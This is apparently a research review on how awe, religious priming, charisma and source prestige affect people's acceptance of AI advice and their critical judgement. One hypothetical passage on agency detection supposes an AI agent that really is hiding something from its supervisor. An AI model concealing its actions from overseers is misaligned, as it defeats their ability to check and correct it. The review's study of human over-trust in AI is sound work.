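Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online, closely following the original procedures. None of the five showed an effect of thinking about God that was statistically different from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications named after the original paper, reports the effect sizes. Expressed as correlations, they were 0.03 for Study 1, 0.02 for Study 2a, 0.03 for Study 2b and 0.00 for Study 3, and the effect in Study 5 was also indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.03 means that thinking about God accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's reliance on AI.

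Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets of results. The original experiments averaged about 300 people. If the true correlation were 0.03, an experiment of that size would detect it less than one time in ten, so a whole series of positive results would be very surprising. Moore and colleagues could not identify the cause of the difference. They also did not retest three of the original experiments, including the one in the dental clinic and one of the two on the role of smallness.

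Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, attribute the discrepancy to two moderators, or conditions that change the size of an effect. One is whether participants actually did the task meant to make them think about God, and the other is how they felt about AI beforehand.

Both suggestions are plausible. Online participants often rush, and those who ignore the instructions and write about something else have not been thinking about God. But reanalysing the data using only people who followed the instructions would be risky. Those who take the trouble to write about God are probably more religious than those who take the trouble to write about an ordinary day, so the two groups would no longer be comparable. The other suggestion is plausible because people who already like AI recommendations have little aversion left to reduce. If that explains the failure, the effect may be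 real but will matter less as people get used to AI. Researchers could settle both points with a new experiment that specified in advance which participants should show the effect.

Another supposed effect of reminders of God has also failed to replicate. Nine studies by Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) all suggested that such reminders encourage people to take risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two preregistered replications with 1,104 people in total, and neither reproduced the effect. This is a reason to be wary of studies that rely on brief religious reminders, though it doesn't show that Karataş and Cutright were wrong about AI.

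Two Japanese experiments suggest that people can feel small without thinking any worse of human judgement, which is where the explanation might fail. In *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, people wrote about either God or their daily activities. The first experiment had 168 participants from three religious groups, and the second had 120 Christians and Shintoists. Writing about God made people feel smaller both times. It did not change how imperfect they thought humans were, how they rated art made by AI, or their preferences for AI when investing.

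The researchers suggest a cultural reason. Many Japanese people see the divine as intimate and equal to them rather than absolute, so the divine may not make human failings stand out. Experiments of this size can also miss modest effects. But Moore and colleagues followed the original procedures and found no effect on reliance on AI, so a special explanation for Japan may be unnecessary.

### Religious people's use of AI

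If thinking about God makes people more open to AI, religious people should be more open to it than others, because they think about God more often. Cutright told Duke's business school that religious people in the experiments were also more open to AI. Results from other researchers' surveys vary with the questions asked.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second. The link remained after controls for age, education, income, social status and politics.

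Zheng and colleagues then tested several possible explanations, two of which are close to the argument about the small self. The first was humility, but religious behaviour had no detectable relationship with either of two measures of intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to admit that one might be wrong. The second was deference to authority. More religious people valued deference more, and people who valued it asked chatbots for moral advice more often. But when the researchers considered the explanations together, deference explained nothing beyond what the others did. The same was true of the tendency to see chatbots as humanlike.

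Religious people sought moral advice more often from everyone, including non-religious sources. This habit was the largest factor, accounting for about 70% of the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots in the first study and about 45% in the second. A belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a little over 20% in each. That belief is closer to deference, but in the second study its relationship with religious behaviour was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for age, politics and other factors.

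The habit may matter less than it appears to. Zheng and colleagues asked how often people prayed, sought advice from other sources and asked a chatbot, all on the same scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Some people choose high numbers on such scales whatever the question, which would make the three answers look more closely related than they are. When the researchers instead asked people how religious they considered themselves, the correlations with asking a chatbot fell to 0.21 and 0.27.

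Asking for advice is also different from taking it, as Zheng and colleagues point out. A woman who discusses a family quarrel with her priest, her sister and a chatbot can compare their answers, and may be less likely to act on bad advice from the chatbot than someone who asks only the chatbot. In the second study, the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots was stronger among people with better access to other sources of moral advice. This is consistent with people using chatbots alongside those sources, but the pattern did not appear with the study's other measures of religiosity and interest in AI advice.

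The surveys in *God or the Machine?* (2026) suggest the opposite. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more likely to see it as a threat. The researchers examined three possible reasons, including the belief that God created humans in his own image and a dislike of "playing God". On this account, reverence for God makes people more suspicious of AI, perhaps because AI seems to intrude on what belongs to God. Awe toward God could therefore make people want to restrain AI.

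*How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a study of students in Poland and the United Kingdom, found that more religious students were more willing to say they trusted AI. The three sets of results can all be true, since people's worry about AI, their stated trust in it and their use of it often don't match. But none of these surveys isolates awe. Religion also involves doctrine, community and years of practice at asking for guidance, any of which could affect how people respond to a machine that gives it.

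### Feeling powerful

In three experiments with Chinese participants, Ren and Hu (2026), in *Feeling powerful and less emotional*, found that feeling powerful made people more open to AI. One might expect the opposite if feeling small also makes people more open to it.

In the first, 229 people imagined being either the owner of a company or an employee, and wrote about how they would feel, think and act. They then imagined going for a skin cancer screening and rated their preference for an AI or a human doctor on a scale from 1 (AI) to 8 (human). The average was 4.89 in the owner group and 5.89 in the employee group, a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations.

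The second experiment used a subtler method, based on the respectful form of "you" in Chinese. 600 people read about a screening in either respectful or neutral language. Those addressed respectfully rated an AI doctor at 6.59 out of 9, compared with 6.13 for the others. The language made no difference to ratings of a human doctor. The respectful wording also barely affected how powerful people felt, raising the average from 3.46 to 3.68, so they may simply have liked a polite AI service.

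Ren and Hu think that people resist AI partly out of an instinctive discomfort with things that are not human, and that powerful people pay less attention to such feelings. To test this, they asked 365 people about an AI dating consultant, a service people choose with their feelings, and an AI financial adviser, which they choose by calculation. Imagining being the boss rather than an employee raised acceptance of the dating consultant from 5.11 to 6.01 out of 9, but barely changed acceptance of the financial adviser (6.02 for employees and 6.06 for bosses). The result fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred people's reliance on feelings from the type of service instead of measuring it.

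These findings do not refute the idea that smallness makes people accept AI, because feeling small differs from feeling powerless. Ren and Hu checked whether their writing task had worked using a scale whose low end stood for feeling powerless, obedient and anxious. Someone admiring the Northern Lights need not feel any of these. Threat-based awe is a closer match, since it involves fear and a loss of control. People who feel that kind of awe at AI might be less willing to use it, which would fit the argument for caution. But the experiments cannot establish that powerlessness makes people less willing to use AI. The first and third had no neutral group, and the second had no powerless group, so feeling powerful could account for all of the differences.

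The results count against a simple version of the argument for deference, in which people turn to AI because they lack confidence in themselves. Ren and Hu's scale partly measured confidence, and people who scored higher on the scale were more willing to use AI. They may also have been less willing to obey it, like bosses who are comfortable hiring any adviser because they can ignore the advice.

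## Whether awe makes people more credulous or more critical

Awe might make people worse at judging what they read and hear, which could lead them to accept bad advice from an AI system even if their self-confidence is intact. Experiments have had mixed results. In some, people who had just felt awe were harder to persuade with poor arguments. In others, they became more inclined to believe that a god directs events, and to mistake a random string of numbers for one that a person had made up. Nearly all of these experiments involved awe at landscapes and views, so the results may not apply to people who are in awe of the person or AI system advising them.

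### Weak arguments

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between systematic processing, which means examining a message's arguments, and heuristic processing, which means relying on a shortcut such as the number of arguments or the eminence of the author. To find out which kind people are using, researchers write a strong and a weak set of arguments for the same proposal. The weak set should be much less persuasive than the strong one to people who examine the arguments, but about equally persuasive to people who rely on a shortcut.

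Earlier persuasion experiments had suggested that good moods make people careless, since happy participants found weak arguments about as convincing as strong ones. Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010), in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, suspected that awe was an exception. They reasoned that if awe evolved to help people make sense of things they do not understand, it should make people examine new information more closely.

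In their first study, 398 students spent up to 12 minutes writing about a memory. One group described the first time they saw a panoramic view, such as the Grand Canyon, and a neutral group described the last time they did their laundry. Five other groups wrote about memories meant to produce other pleasant emotions. The students then took what they thought was a separate survey, in which they read nine arguments for making everyone at their university pass a comprehensive exam before graduating.

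A strong argument was that average starting salaries had risen by more than $6,000 at a university that introduced such exams, compared with $850 at similar universities. The weak version was that a professor's son had asked his friends about the exams, and just over 55% liked the idea in principle. The students then rated the proposal on scales such as foolish to wise.

The second study, with 337 students, tested whether awe keeps people from being swayed by an impressive source. The students read a story of about 500 words and imagined themselves as the main character. In the awe version, the character visits Paris for the first time and looks out from the top of the Eiffel Tower. The neutral story was again about laundry. Everyone then read an essay calling for harsher grading, with an average grade of C. Its arguments were deliberately weak, such as the claim that students would feel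 better about themselves, but it was attributed to a distinguished professor of education at Harvard, and its layout suggested a well-known journal.

The table compares how persuasive each group found the weak arguments with how persuasive the neutral group found them. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the emotion had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat values below .05 as statistically significant.

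| Emotion | Study 1: weak arguments for exams | Study 2: weak essay by a Harvard professor |
|---|---|---|
| Awe | less persuasive (*p* = .034) | less persuasive (*p* = .036) |
| Nurturant love (caring for someone) | less persuasive (*p* = .032) | less persuasive (*p* = .031) |
| Amusement | more persuasive (*p* = .018) | more persuasive (*p* = .086) |
| Enthusiasm (looking forward to something) | more persuasive (*p* = .055) | more persuasive (*p* = .042) |
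| Attachment love (feeling cared for) | more persuasive (*p* = .062) | not included |
| Contentment | no clear difference (*p* = .23) | not included |

In the first study, none of the emotions changed how persuasive students found the strong arguments. If equal numbers of students read the strong and weak arguments, the gap between the ratings of the two sets was about 1.25 standard deviations in the awe group and 0.6 in the neutral group. Awe therefore seems to have made students better at telling good arguments from bad, rather than more hostile to arguments in general. That change would be desirable in someone who checks an AI system's work, but it was small. Awe accounted for only about 1% of the variation in students' ratings.

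The Harvard essay is the closer parallel to AI, because a chatbot's reputation can work as a shortcut, as a professor's title does. But the second study is harder to interpret because it had no strong version of the essay. The awe group may have disliked the proposal for reasons unrelated to its arguments. Griskevicius and colleagues raise this possibility for nurturant love, and it may apply to awe too. Students who had just imagined a trip to Paris may have been less keen on harsher grading than those who had imagined measuring out detergent.

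The students' own accounts of their thoughts are inconclusive. The awe group listed more thoughts about the essay than the neutral group did, an average of 7.17 against 5.12, which suggests that they examined it more closely. But these thoughts were not more critical on balance. The awe group listed 2.98 favourable and 2.23 unfavourable thoughts, while the neutral group listed 2.00 and 1.94. The number of thoughts did not predict how persuasive the students found the essay. The awe group rated the situation in their story as slightly less certain, but the researchers could not show that this uncertainty explained the effect.

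The two *p*-values for awe, .034 and .036, are also close to the conventional limit. An experiment with a good chance of detecting a real effect usually produces a smaller value, so these results are weaker evidence than they might appear. *Persuasion Processing*, a conference poster by Parmley, Zhang and colleagues (2020), offers some support. In that study, people who felt serene were more susceptible to weak arguments than people who felt awe. However, the difference may be due to serenity making people less critical rather than awe making them more critical.

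### Remembering what actually happened

People also rely on shortcuts when they remember things. A lawyer who skims a contract drafted by an AI system may later "remember" a standard clause that the contract lacks, because such contracts usually have one. If awe makes people pay attention to what is in front of them, they should make fewer such mistakes.

Danvers and Shiota tested this in three studies reported in *Going off script* (2017). Participants felt awe or another emotion, then heard a story about a romantic dinner and answered true-or-false questions about it. The questions included whether the waiter poured wine, which is typical of such a dinner, and whether the waiter wore glasses, which is neither typical nor unusual (Ihm, *Awe and Accommodation*, 2021). In all three studies, people who had felt awe were less likely to "remember" typical details that the story had not included.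 Only one study clearly showed that they were also better at remembering details such as the glasses.

Ihm then tried a similar test with pictures. Eighty-three students recalled an experience of either awe or amusement and looked at photographs of kitchens, bathrooms and other rooms for two seconds each. They then saw single objects and said whether each had appeared in the photographs. The awe group wrongly recognised an average of 6.2 of the 24 objects that had not appeared, and the amusement group 8.5.

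This fits the idea that awe makes people more accurate, but some details complicate it. Awe reduced false memories in general, not specifically of objects that belong in such rooms, and the awe group was no better at recognising things that were out of place, such as a pepper grinder in a bathroom. The awe group also showed weak signs of being more reluctant to say they recognised anything, which would reduce false memories without improving their memory. The study compared awe with amusement, which made people less critical in Griskevicius and colleagues' experiments, so the difference could come partly from the amusement group doing badly.

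In another experiment, Ihm tested whether awe helps people abandon a familiar method, using puzzles in which people measure out water with jars of fixed sizes. For example, to get 18 gallons from jars holding 12, 40 and 5, you fill the 40-gallon jar, then pour off 12 gallons, 5 gallons and another 5. After six puzzles that needed this roundabout method, 155 students recalled an experience of awe or amusement, then tried three puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. The awe group used the old method 0.44 times on average and the amusement group 0.49 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

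People in either group who reported more awe used the old method less, with a correlation of −0.30. But people who report a lot of awe may also be more inclined to try new methods. A moving experience will not necessarily stop someone from habitually accepting an AI system's suggestions.

### Supernatural belief and random numbers

Valdesolo and Graham (2014) reached a less flattering conclusion in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*. They studied agency detection, the tendency to see events as the work of a mind with intentions. Their five studies had 509 participants in total:

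| Study | Participants | Films | Effect of awe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | awe, amusement, neutral | more supernatural belief |
| 2 | 81 | awe, amusement, neutral | more supernatural belief, linked to lower tolerance for uncertainty |
| 3 | 120 | awe, amusement, neutral | more perception of human intention in number strings |
| 4 | 76 | awe, neutral | more perception of human intention in number strings, linked to lower tolerance for uncertainty |
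| 5 | 112 | commercials with natural or happy scenes | more supernatural belief |

The awe film in the first four studies showed grand scenery from the BBC series *Planet Earth*, while the neutral film was a news interview. Some participants then reported how strongly they believed that events unfold according to the plan of a god or other non-human being. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*, awe also increased supernatural belief when people watched impossible scenes, such as a massive waterfall pouring through city streets. The effect therefore did not depend on people thinking that someone must have created the natural scenery.

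Other participants judged whether a computer or a person had produced strings of numbers. Those who had watched the awe film were more likely to attribute random strings to a person. Valdesolo and Graham explained both results by proposing that awe makes people uncomfortable with not knowing, and that people find it satisfying to explain things as the work of a mind with a purpose.

The number task is more relevant to credulity than the measure of belief in divine control, because a person can believe in divine control after careful thought, but attributing a randomly generated string to a human is a mistake. But people who answer "a human" more often may only have become more inclined to see a mind at work, without becoming worse at telling the two kinds of string apart. The groups were also small, with about 27 people each in Study 2, and larger studies in *A series of replication attempts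 of experimental awe-induction effects* did not reproduce the results.

There is also some doubt about the wider theory that people are quick to see minds where none exist. *Religion and Morality* gives the evolutionary argument that natural selection should favour seeing too many agents, because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a rustling tree for one only wastes a moment. But *I see moving people* reports that when researchers made moving figures harder to see, people missed the figures more often instead of seeing ones that were not there. People with stronger supernatural beliefs were no more prone to false alarms than others. If awe does make people see intention in random events, uncertainty alone may not explain it.

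### People who often feel awe

People prone to awe do not seem especially credulous. *Awe as a Scientific Emotion* (Gottlieb, Keltner and Lombrozo, 2018) reports six surveys with just over 4,000 American participants in total. The surveys measured how readily people felt awe and six other pleasant emotions, and the researchers compared the answers with several measures of scientific thinking. Their analyses controlled for the other emotions, belief in God and education.

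In the first three surveys, people who were more prone to awe had a better understanding of how science works, for example that scientists keep testing and revising their theories. The coefficients were 0.35, 0.18 and 0.20, respectively. In the fourth, awe-prone people were more likely to reject the claim that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so. The fifth used different questions about evolution, and the link between proneness to awe and preferring evolution to creationism fell just short of statistical significance.

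The sixth survey, of 2,035 people, is the most relevant to seeing intention where there is none. Participants had 5.5 seconds to judge plausible-sounding statements that wrongly give a purpose to something that has none, such as that lightning releases electricity "in order to travel". Awe-prone people rejected slightly more of these statements (coefficient 0.10), which is nearly the reverse of what Valdesolo and Graham found with their number strings.

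Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that feeling awe in the moment may have different effects from being prone to awe. People who had just felt awe tolerated uncertainty less in Valdesolo and Graham's experiments, but in other research, people who often feel awe tolerate it more. Perhaps people who regularly meet things they cannot explain get used to uncertainty. If so, a researcher who has worked with surprising AI systems for years might respond to a new one more calmly than someone who has never seen such a system before.

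However, the surveys cannot show that awe made anyone more scientific. Learning about science could give people more occasions for awe, or a third trait could produce both. Part of the link also comes from how the questionnaire measures awe. One of its six statements about awe is "I seek out experiences that challenge my understanding of the world", which describes a scientific attitude at least as well as it describes an emotion. In the second survey, the link between awe and understanding science was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for people's desire for definite answers.

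### Wanting an explanation

Valdesolo and Graham proposed that awe makes people want an explanation but doesn't determine which one they choose. A religious person would turn to God and a secular person to science, which would reconcile awe's religious and scientific sides. By extension, awe could make people either credulous or critical, depending on the explanations available to them.

Valdesolo and colleagues tested part of this idea in three experiments. *How Awe Shapes Views of Science*, a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, describes them, and Jarrett's *Awe-inspiring documentaries could turn people away from science* (2016) gives further details. In the first experiment, 127 students said how religious they were, watched a five-minute film meant to produce awe, amusement or no particular emotion, and then answered ten questions about their belief in science. The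 film made no difference overall, but religious students who watched the awe film believed in science less than those who watched the others. Among non-religious students, belief in science did not differ by film.

The second experiment, run online, produced a similar result. Awe reduced religious people's belief that science provides order and predictability. Non-religious people's belief rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

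In the third experiment, participants compared an account of evolution as following certain paths with one that emphasised randomness. Awe increased non-religious people's preference for the orderly account. Religious people tended to prefer it whatever film they had watched.

These results support only part of the reconciliation. Awe moved religious people away from science, and perhaps towards religion. But it did not make non-religious people believe in science more, and it drew them to the less accurate scientific account, because randomness is a defining feature of evolution. Awe seems to have made people want an explanation that felt complete, whether or not it was correct. Conspiracy theories can feel complete, and so can answers from a chatbot that responds to every question fluently and without hesitation.

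The reconciliation also doesn't easily explain the persuasion experiments. A Harvard professor who confidently proposes a solution to grade inflation offers the kind of order that people in awe supposedly want, yet awe made students less receptive. One possible explanation is that people in both sets of experiments wanted to resolve their uncertainty, but only the students reading arguments could do so by examining the material closely. They could notice that the arguments were poor, whereas no amount of study would reveal who made a random string of numbers.

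If this is right, the effect of awe on AI users would depend partly on how easily they can check what they read. Suppose an AI system impresses an accountant with its grasp of tax law. Awe might lead her to look up the relevant rules if the system cites them, but if it gives only a conclusion, she may settle for the first explanation she thinks of, such as that the system understands tax law better than anyone. Giving people evidence they can examine would then matter most when a system is most impressive. No experiment described here tested this directly, and because the theory can explain both credulity and criticism after the fact, it is easy to fit to almost any result.

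A harder test would use pseudo-profound statements, such as "Wholeness is the silence in which every question unfolds," which seem to explain something deep but have no clear meaning to check. People should rate these statements as more profound after feeling awe if it makes them seize on whatever seems to make sense of the world, and as less profound if it makes them more critical in general. Researchers could run a similar test with conspiracy theories, which would also let them vary how much evidence participants were given to examine.

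### When awe is part of the message

In all of the experiments so far, the source of awe was unrelated to the topic of the message, as with the Grand Canyon and university exams, or Paris and grading. People may respond differently when the message itself inspires awe. They may welcome its conclusion because it fits what they are feeling, and they may have less reason to examine its arguments because the message barely relies on them.

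Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022), in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, tested environmental messages in a preregistered experiment with 1,507 American adults. One group watched just over a minute of waterfalls, snowy mountains and night skies, set to uplifting music. A second group saw the same pictures with a comic voice-over instead of the music. At the end, the first film called Earth "awesome", the second called it "hilarious", and both asked viewers to act against air pollution or climate change. A third group watched a film on an unrelated subject, such as travel tips.

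Compared with the unrelated film, the awe film increased belief in climate change, the perceived risk from it, support for low-carbon policies, and people's intentions to change their own habits and to campaign. The effects were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.11 and 0.16. The awe film also did better than the comic one on policy support and both kinds of intention, so the pictures alone do not explain its effects, but the music might, since only the awe film had it.

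The film achieved this with hardly any facts or arguments. This is consistent with the findings of Griskevicius and colleagues, since viewers had no weak arguments to reject, but it suggests that people in awe are not always hard to persuade. A film that shows an AI system's most spectacular achievements to swelling music might likewise persuade people without making a case they could check.

The experiment also suggests that awe can increase support for regulation. Participants became more willing to contact officials and to back policies such as government investment in renewable energy. However, the awe film included instructions on what to do, and Skurka and colleagues did not test an equally inspiring film with different instructions. Awe might be useful both to a campaign for stricter rules on AI and to a company selling AI.

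Intentions are also cheap. The researchers gave participants a link to learn more about protecting the environment, and only 23 people clicked on it.

Even here, the awe was at the Earth, the subject of the message, and not at whoever was asking people to act. Awe at the source could work differently, because the source's brilliance may seem like a reason to believe what it says. A person awed by a chatbot who then reads its advice is in awe of the source, whereas the students who had imagined the Eiffel Tower had no particular reason to be in awe of the professor whose essay they rejected.

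### Seeing intention in a chatbot

If awe does make people see intention in random events, chatbots would give them plenty of opportunities, because a chatbot usually selects its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A woman who asks one to suggest names for her daughter may get her late grandmother's name by coincidence. If she is already in awe of the system, she might conclude that it understood what the name would mean to her, and trust it more on other matters.

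A user in awe of AI might find reasons for its mistakes. If a chatbot recommends an odd mixture of investments, a user who assumes that every detail has a purpose may take it for a strategy too clever to understand. Valdesolo and Graham found that a similar belief, that events unfold according to a plan, was stronger after people felt awe. A user who thinks the answer came from a fallible process would be more likely to ask for the reasoning, or to repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

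Seeing intention can also make people suspicious. A supervisor who notices that an AI agent has deleted a file might suspect it of hiding something when it was only cleaning up after a failed task. That mistake would waste an afternoon, but the same suspicion could help the supervisor catch a system that really was hiding something. Whether agency detection leads to deference or caution therefore depends on what people think the system intends. They may stop checking if they think it wants to help, and check more if they think it has aims of its own.

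Two experiments in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* provide a little evidence about whether awe makes people see more of a mind in machines. The 625 and 570 participants rated how much of a mind eight things had, including a robot, a dog, a tree and God. Neither watching a film of Yosemite National Park nor writing about awe made a detectable difference to the average rating. The average was 2.76 out of 6 after the Yosemite film, compared with 2.71 after an amusing film and 2.67 after a neutral one. Averaging over all eight things could hide a change in how people saw the robot. The participants were also in awe of nature, which gave them no new reason to think that a robot has a mind, whereas a machine's own feats might.

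## Awe at leaders and experts

Leaders and experts can both awe people and advise them, as can AI systems, so research on how people treat leaders and experts is closer to the case of AI than research on awe at scenery. Its weakness is that researchers have mostly varied a person's charisma or authority and assumed that awe followed.

### Awe as a response to rank

Keltner and Haidt suggested in 2003 that awe began as the feeling of a low-ranking member of a group toward a powerful leader. Fights over rank are harmful, especially for those likely to lose. Someone who revered the leader would avoid such fights and follow the leader's directions, and a group with many such followers would hold together better. According to the Greater Good Science Center's summary of the idea, cultures later extended the emotion to other things, such as storms or cathedrals.

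If this is right, awe originally served to make people defer, and an AI system that outperforms its users might trigger it much as a chief once did. But emotions can acquire new uses. Disgust, for example, probably evolved to protect people from rotten food, and people now also feel it toward corrupt politicians.

The evidence about awe's origin is also thin. The psychologists Alice Chirico and David Yaden think that awe may instead have drawn people to safe places with wide views, where they could see predators coming. One study found that children prefer high positions with sweeping views, though they could like a view without being awed by it. *The expression of awe*, a review of how people show awe in their faces and voices, describes a third theory, that awe evolved to bind individuals into groups. People can feel part of a group without revering its leader.

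The most common subject in the stories of awe from 26 countries was other people's courage and kindness. This fits the idea that awe began as a response to people better than the idea that it began as a response to scenery, but people of any rank can show courage and kindness.

An experiment in *Relation Between Awe and Environmentalism* fits the rank theory less well. Awe, induced by either natural scenes or social sources, lowered people's social dominance orientation, which is roughly how far a person approves of some groups ranking above others. If awe existed to keep people content with a hierarchy, one might expect the opposite. Still, a person can dislike inequality between groups and obey a leader, as members of many revolutionary movements have.

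Whom people look up to may matter as much as the feeling itself. *Admiration regulates social hierarchy* set out to test whether admiration for the powerful discourages people from challenging the social order. It also argues that admiration can weaken a hierarchy when people admire someone other than the powerful. An employee who admires a union organiser, for example, may become less obedient to her boss. Similarly, someone in awe of a scientist who warns about AI might defer to the scientist and so support stricter control of AI.

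### Charismatic leaders

In July 2008 Jochen Menges, then a doctoral student researching leadership, joined a crowd of 200,000 in Berlin to hear Barack Obama speak. Menges felt "mesmerized" and expected to see happy faces, but the people around him "were just frozen". In *The awestruck effect* (2015), Menges, Kilduff and colleagues argued that charismatic leaders stir their followers' emotions while making them hide what they feel. They ran three studies with several hundred participants at universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland.

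TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017) describes two of the studies. In one, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general. They then watched a film clip of a couple reuniting or a couple losing a friend, while a camera recorded their faces. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion, whichever clip they watched.

In the other, students imagined that they had worked for six months at a company where their boss was high or low in charisma, or high or low in individualised consideration, meaning warmth and attention to each employee. They then imagined presenting an important project, after months of hard work, to senior managers who either invited them to a workshop or withdrew support. A questionnaire measured how much they suppressed their emotions. Students with a highly charismatic boss suppressed them more, whether the news was good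 or bad, while those with a highly considerate boss suppressed them less.

Menges thinks hiding their emotions makes followers easier to influence, because the mental effort leaves less for remembering and scrutinising what the leader says. But the researchers tested only whether followers hide their emotions, and the rest of the argument relies on other research into the effects of suppressing emotion. In the two studies that TED describes, the researchers recorded people's faces and their answers about suppression, but did not measure awe. The students could have hidden their emotions because they were intimidated or thought a composed manner suited an important boss. Respect for competence is a less obvious explanation, since people can smile at someone whose competence they respect.

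*The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion* (Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument more directly. Trained male and female actors gave speeches in a charismatic or neutral style. In the first experiment, 100 people watched a speech, and the researchers measured how well they noticed false information and remembered what the speaker had said. The second, with 140 people, measured how persuasive the speech was and whether it made viewers more helpful.

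People who watched the charismatic speakers recognised fewer of the speaker's messages afterwards. However, the researchers found no effect of charisma on how well people detected false information, how persuasive they found the speech or how much they helped. The first experiment had about 50 people for each style of speech and could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so it may have missed a smaller loss of vigilance.

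The memory result is the opposite of Danvers and Shiota's finding that people made fewer memory errors after feeling awe. Charisma may distract people without awing them, or awe at a speaker may work differently from awe at scenery. Researchers could test these explanations by asking viewers how much awe they felt and checking whether the more awed viewers remembered less.

Menges and colleagues' finding would apply to AI only if people had some reason to hide their feelings from a machine. An employee who looks doubtful in front of a powerful boss may damage her career, but someone typing to a chatbot at home can show her doubts freely. Chatbots also resemble the considerate boss more than the charismatic one, because they answer one person at a time and respond to that person's concerns. Menges recommends that leaders write down their messages as well as deliver them in speeches, because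 readers have the distance to assess them critically. Users of a text chatbot already have that distance. The finding might apply better to an AI system that speaks in a commanding voice during a meeting, where other people can see who looks unconvinced.

### Awe borrowed from the setting

Cambridge Judge Business School's *The power and peril of charismatic leadership* describes experiments that McGuire, Menges and colleagues published in 2024. Participants rated the charisma of a leader pictured in front of either plain walls or grand backgrounds such as mountains, large buildings and city views. The grand backgrounds raised ratings of a relatively unknown leader but had little or no effect on ratings of one already known to be charismatic.

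Respect for competence does not easily explain this result, because standing in front of a mountain is not evidence of competence. The result suggests that people can attribute to a person an impression that comes from the surroundings. A new AI system might likewise seem more impressive if its makers introduce it in a spectacular hall, though this advantage should fade once people know the system. But the participants rated charisma and did not decide whether to follow anyone's advice.

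McGuire, Menges and others have since proposed, but not yet tested, a theory of what makes leaders awe-inspiring. They list four kinds of behaviour: charismatic speech and gestures, exceptional performance, presenting problems in a surprising new way, and self-sacrifice, which includes admitting mistakes in public. An AI system can perform exceptionally and present problems in new ways. It can also admit mistakes, but a chatbot loses nothing by apologising, so users have less reason to see its apology as a sacrifice.

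According to the theory, awe at leaders can lead to hero worship and a loss of critical thinking. The Business School gives the example of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company, Theranos, was valued at $9 billion before it emerged that the technology did not work. Holmes inspired awe in her employees, but they and the company's investors also heard false claims about the technology. People who believed those claims had a reason to trust Holmes even without awe, so the case cannot show how much harm the awe did.

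### The guru effect

Readers usually fault obscure writing but often forgive it in a famous thinker. In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) tried to explain why people "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Sperber had lived in Paris when Jean-Paul Sartre, Jacques Lacan and Jacques Derrida, all notoriously difficult writers, were celebrated there.

A student might open a book by a philosopher her teachers admire and, because she trusts them, expect it to say something true and important. When she reaches a paragraph that makes no sense to her, she assumes it has a meaning worth finding and works at it, whereas she would blame the writing if the author were a stranger. She may arrive at an interesting idea and credit it to the philosopher, even if it is largely her own. Or she may find nothing and conclude that the idea is too deep for her. Either way, the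 paragraph's difficulty raises her opinion of its author.

She could reasonably say that she doesn't understand the paragraph and so cannot judge it. Her mistake is to treat her failure to understand it as evidence that it is deep.

The effect can then grow as it spreads from person to person. If the student praises the book, her friends have one more reason to trust the philosopher and to persevere with the next obscure paragraph. If forty people praise a lecture that none of them followed, a newcomer may think that forty people have checked the argument. She may also keep her doubts to herself, for fear of being the only one who missed the point. Sperber calls the result a "runaway phenomenon of overappreciation".

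Sperber's explanation relies on trust and interpretation, and it works whether or not the student feels awe. In Sperber's English text, obscurity inspires awe, but in the French translation, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), it inspires "le respect", which leaves room for doubt about the emotion. Respect for competence could produce everything the student does, and it is often justified. People who cannot follow Einstein's papers are right to think them deep, because many physicists can follow them and have tested their predictions.

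The guru effect could occur with an AI system if its users trusted it, failed to understand some of its output and had no independent way to check it. A user who can't follow a long display of the system's reasoning might, for instance, take it as a sign of superior understanding. But a confused user can ask a chatbot for a plainer answer as many times as she likes, which works against the effect. If the plainer answer is trivial or wrong, she has some reason to doubt the original. Users in awe may be less inclined to ask, but Sperber does not estimate how often that happens.

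### The Einstein effect

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested how much the source of a meaningless text affects its credibility. They generated two three-sentence statements with a website that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences. Each of 10,195 people in 24 countries read both statements, one attributed to "a spiritual authority in world religions" and the other to "a scientific authority in the field of particle physics". The researchers varied which statement went with which source.

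The spiritual leader's statement came with a photograph of a man in robes against a purple galaxy. The scientist appeared in an old-fashioned suit, in front of a chalkboard covered in equations. Participants rated each statement's credibility and importance from 1 to 7.

In all 24 countries, people on average found the scientist's nonsense more credible than the guru's, with an overall gap of 0.70 points, or 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the two sources to do about equally well overall, with religious people preferring the guru. The gap was smaller among religious people but did not reverse. The model's estimates imply a gap of about 0.9 points for people one standard deviation less religious than average and about 0.5 for people one standard deviation more religious.

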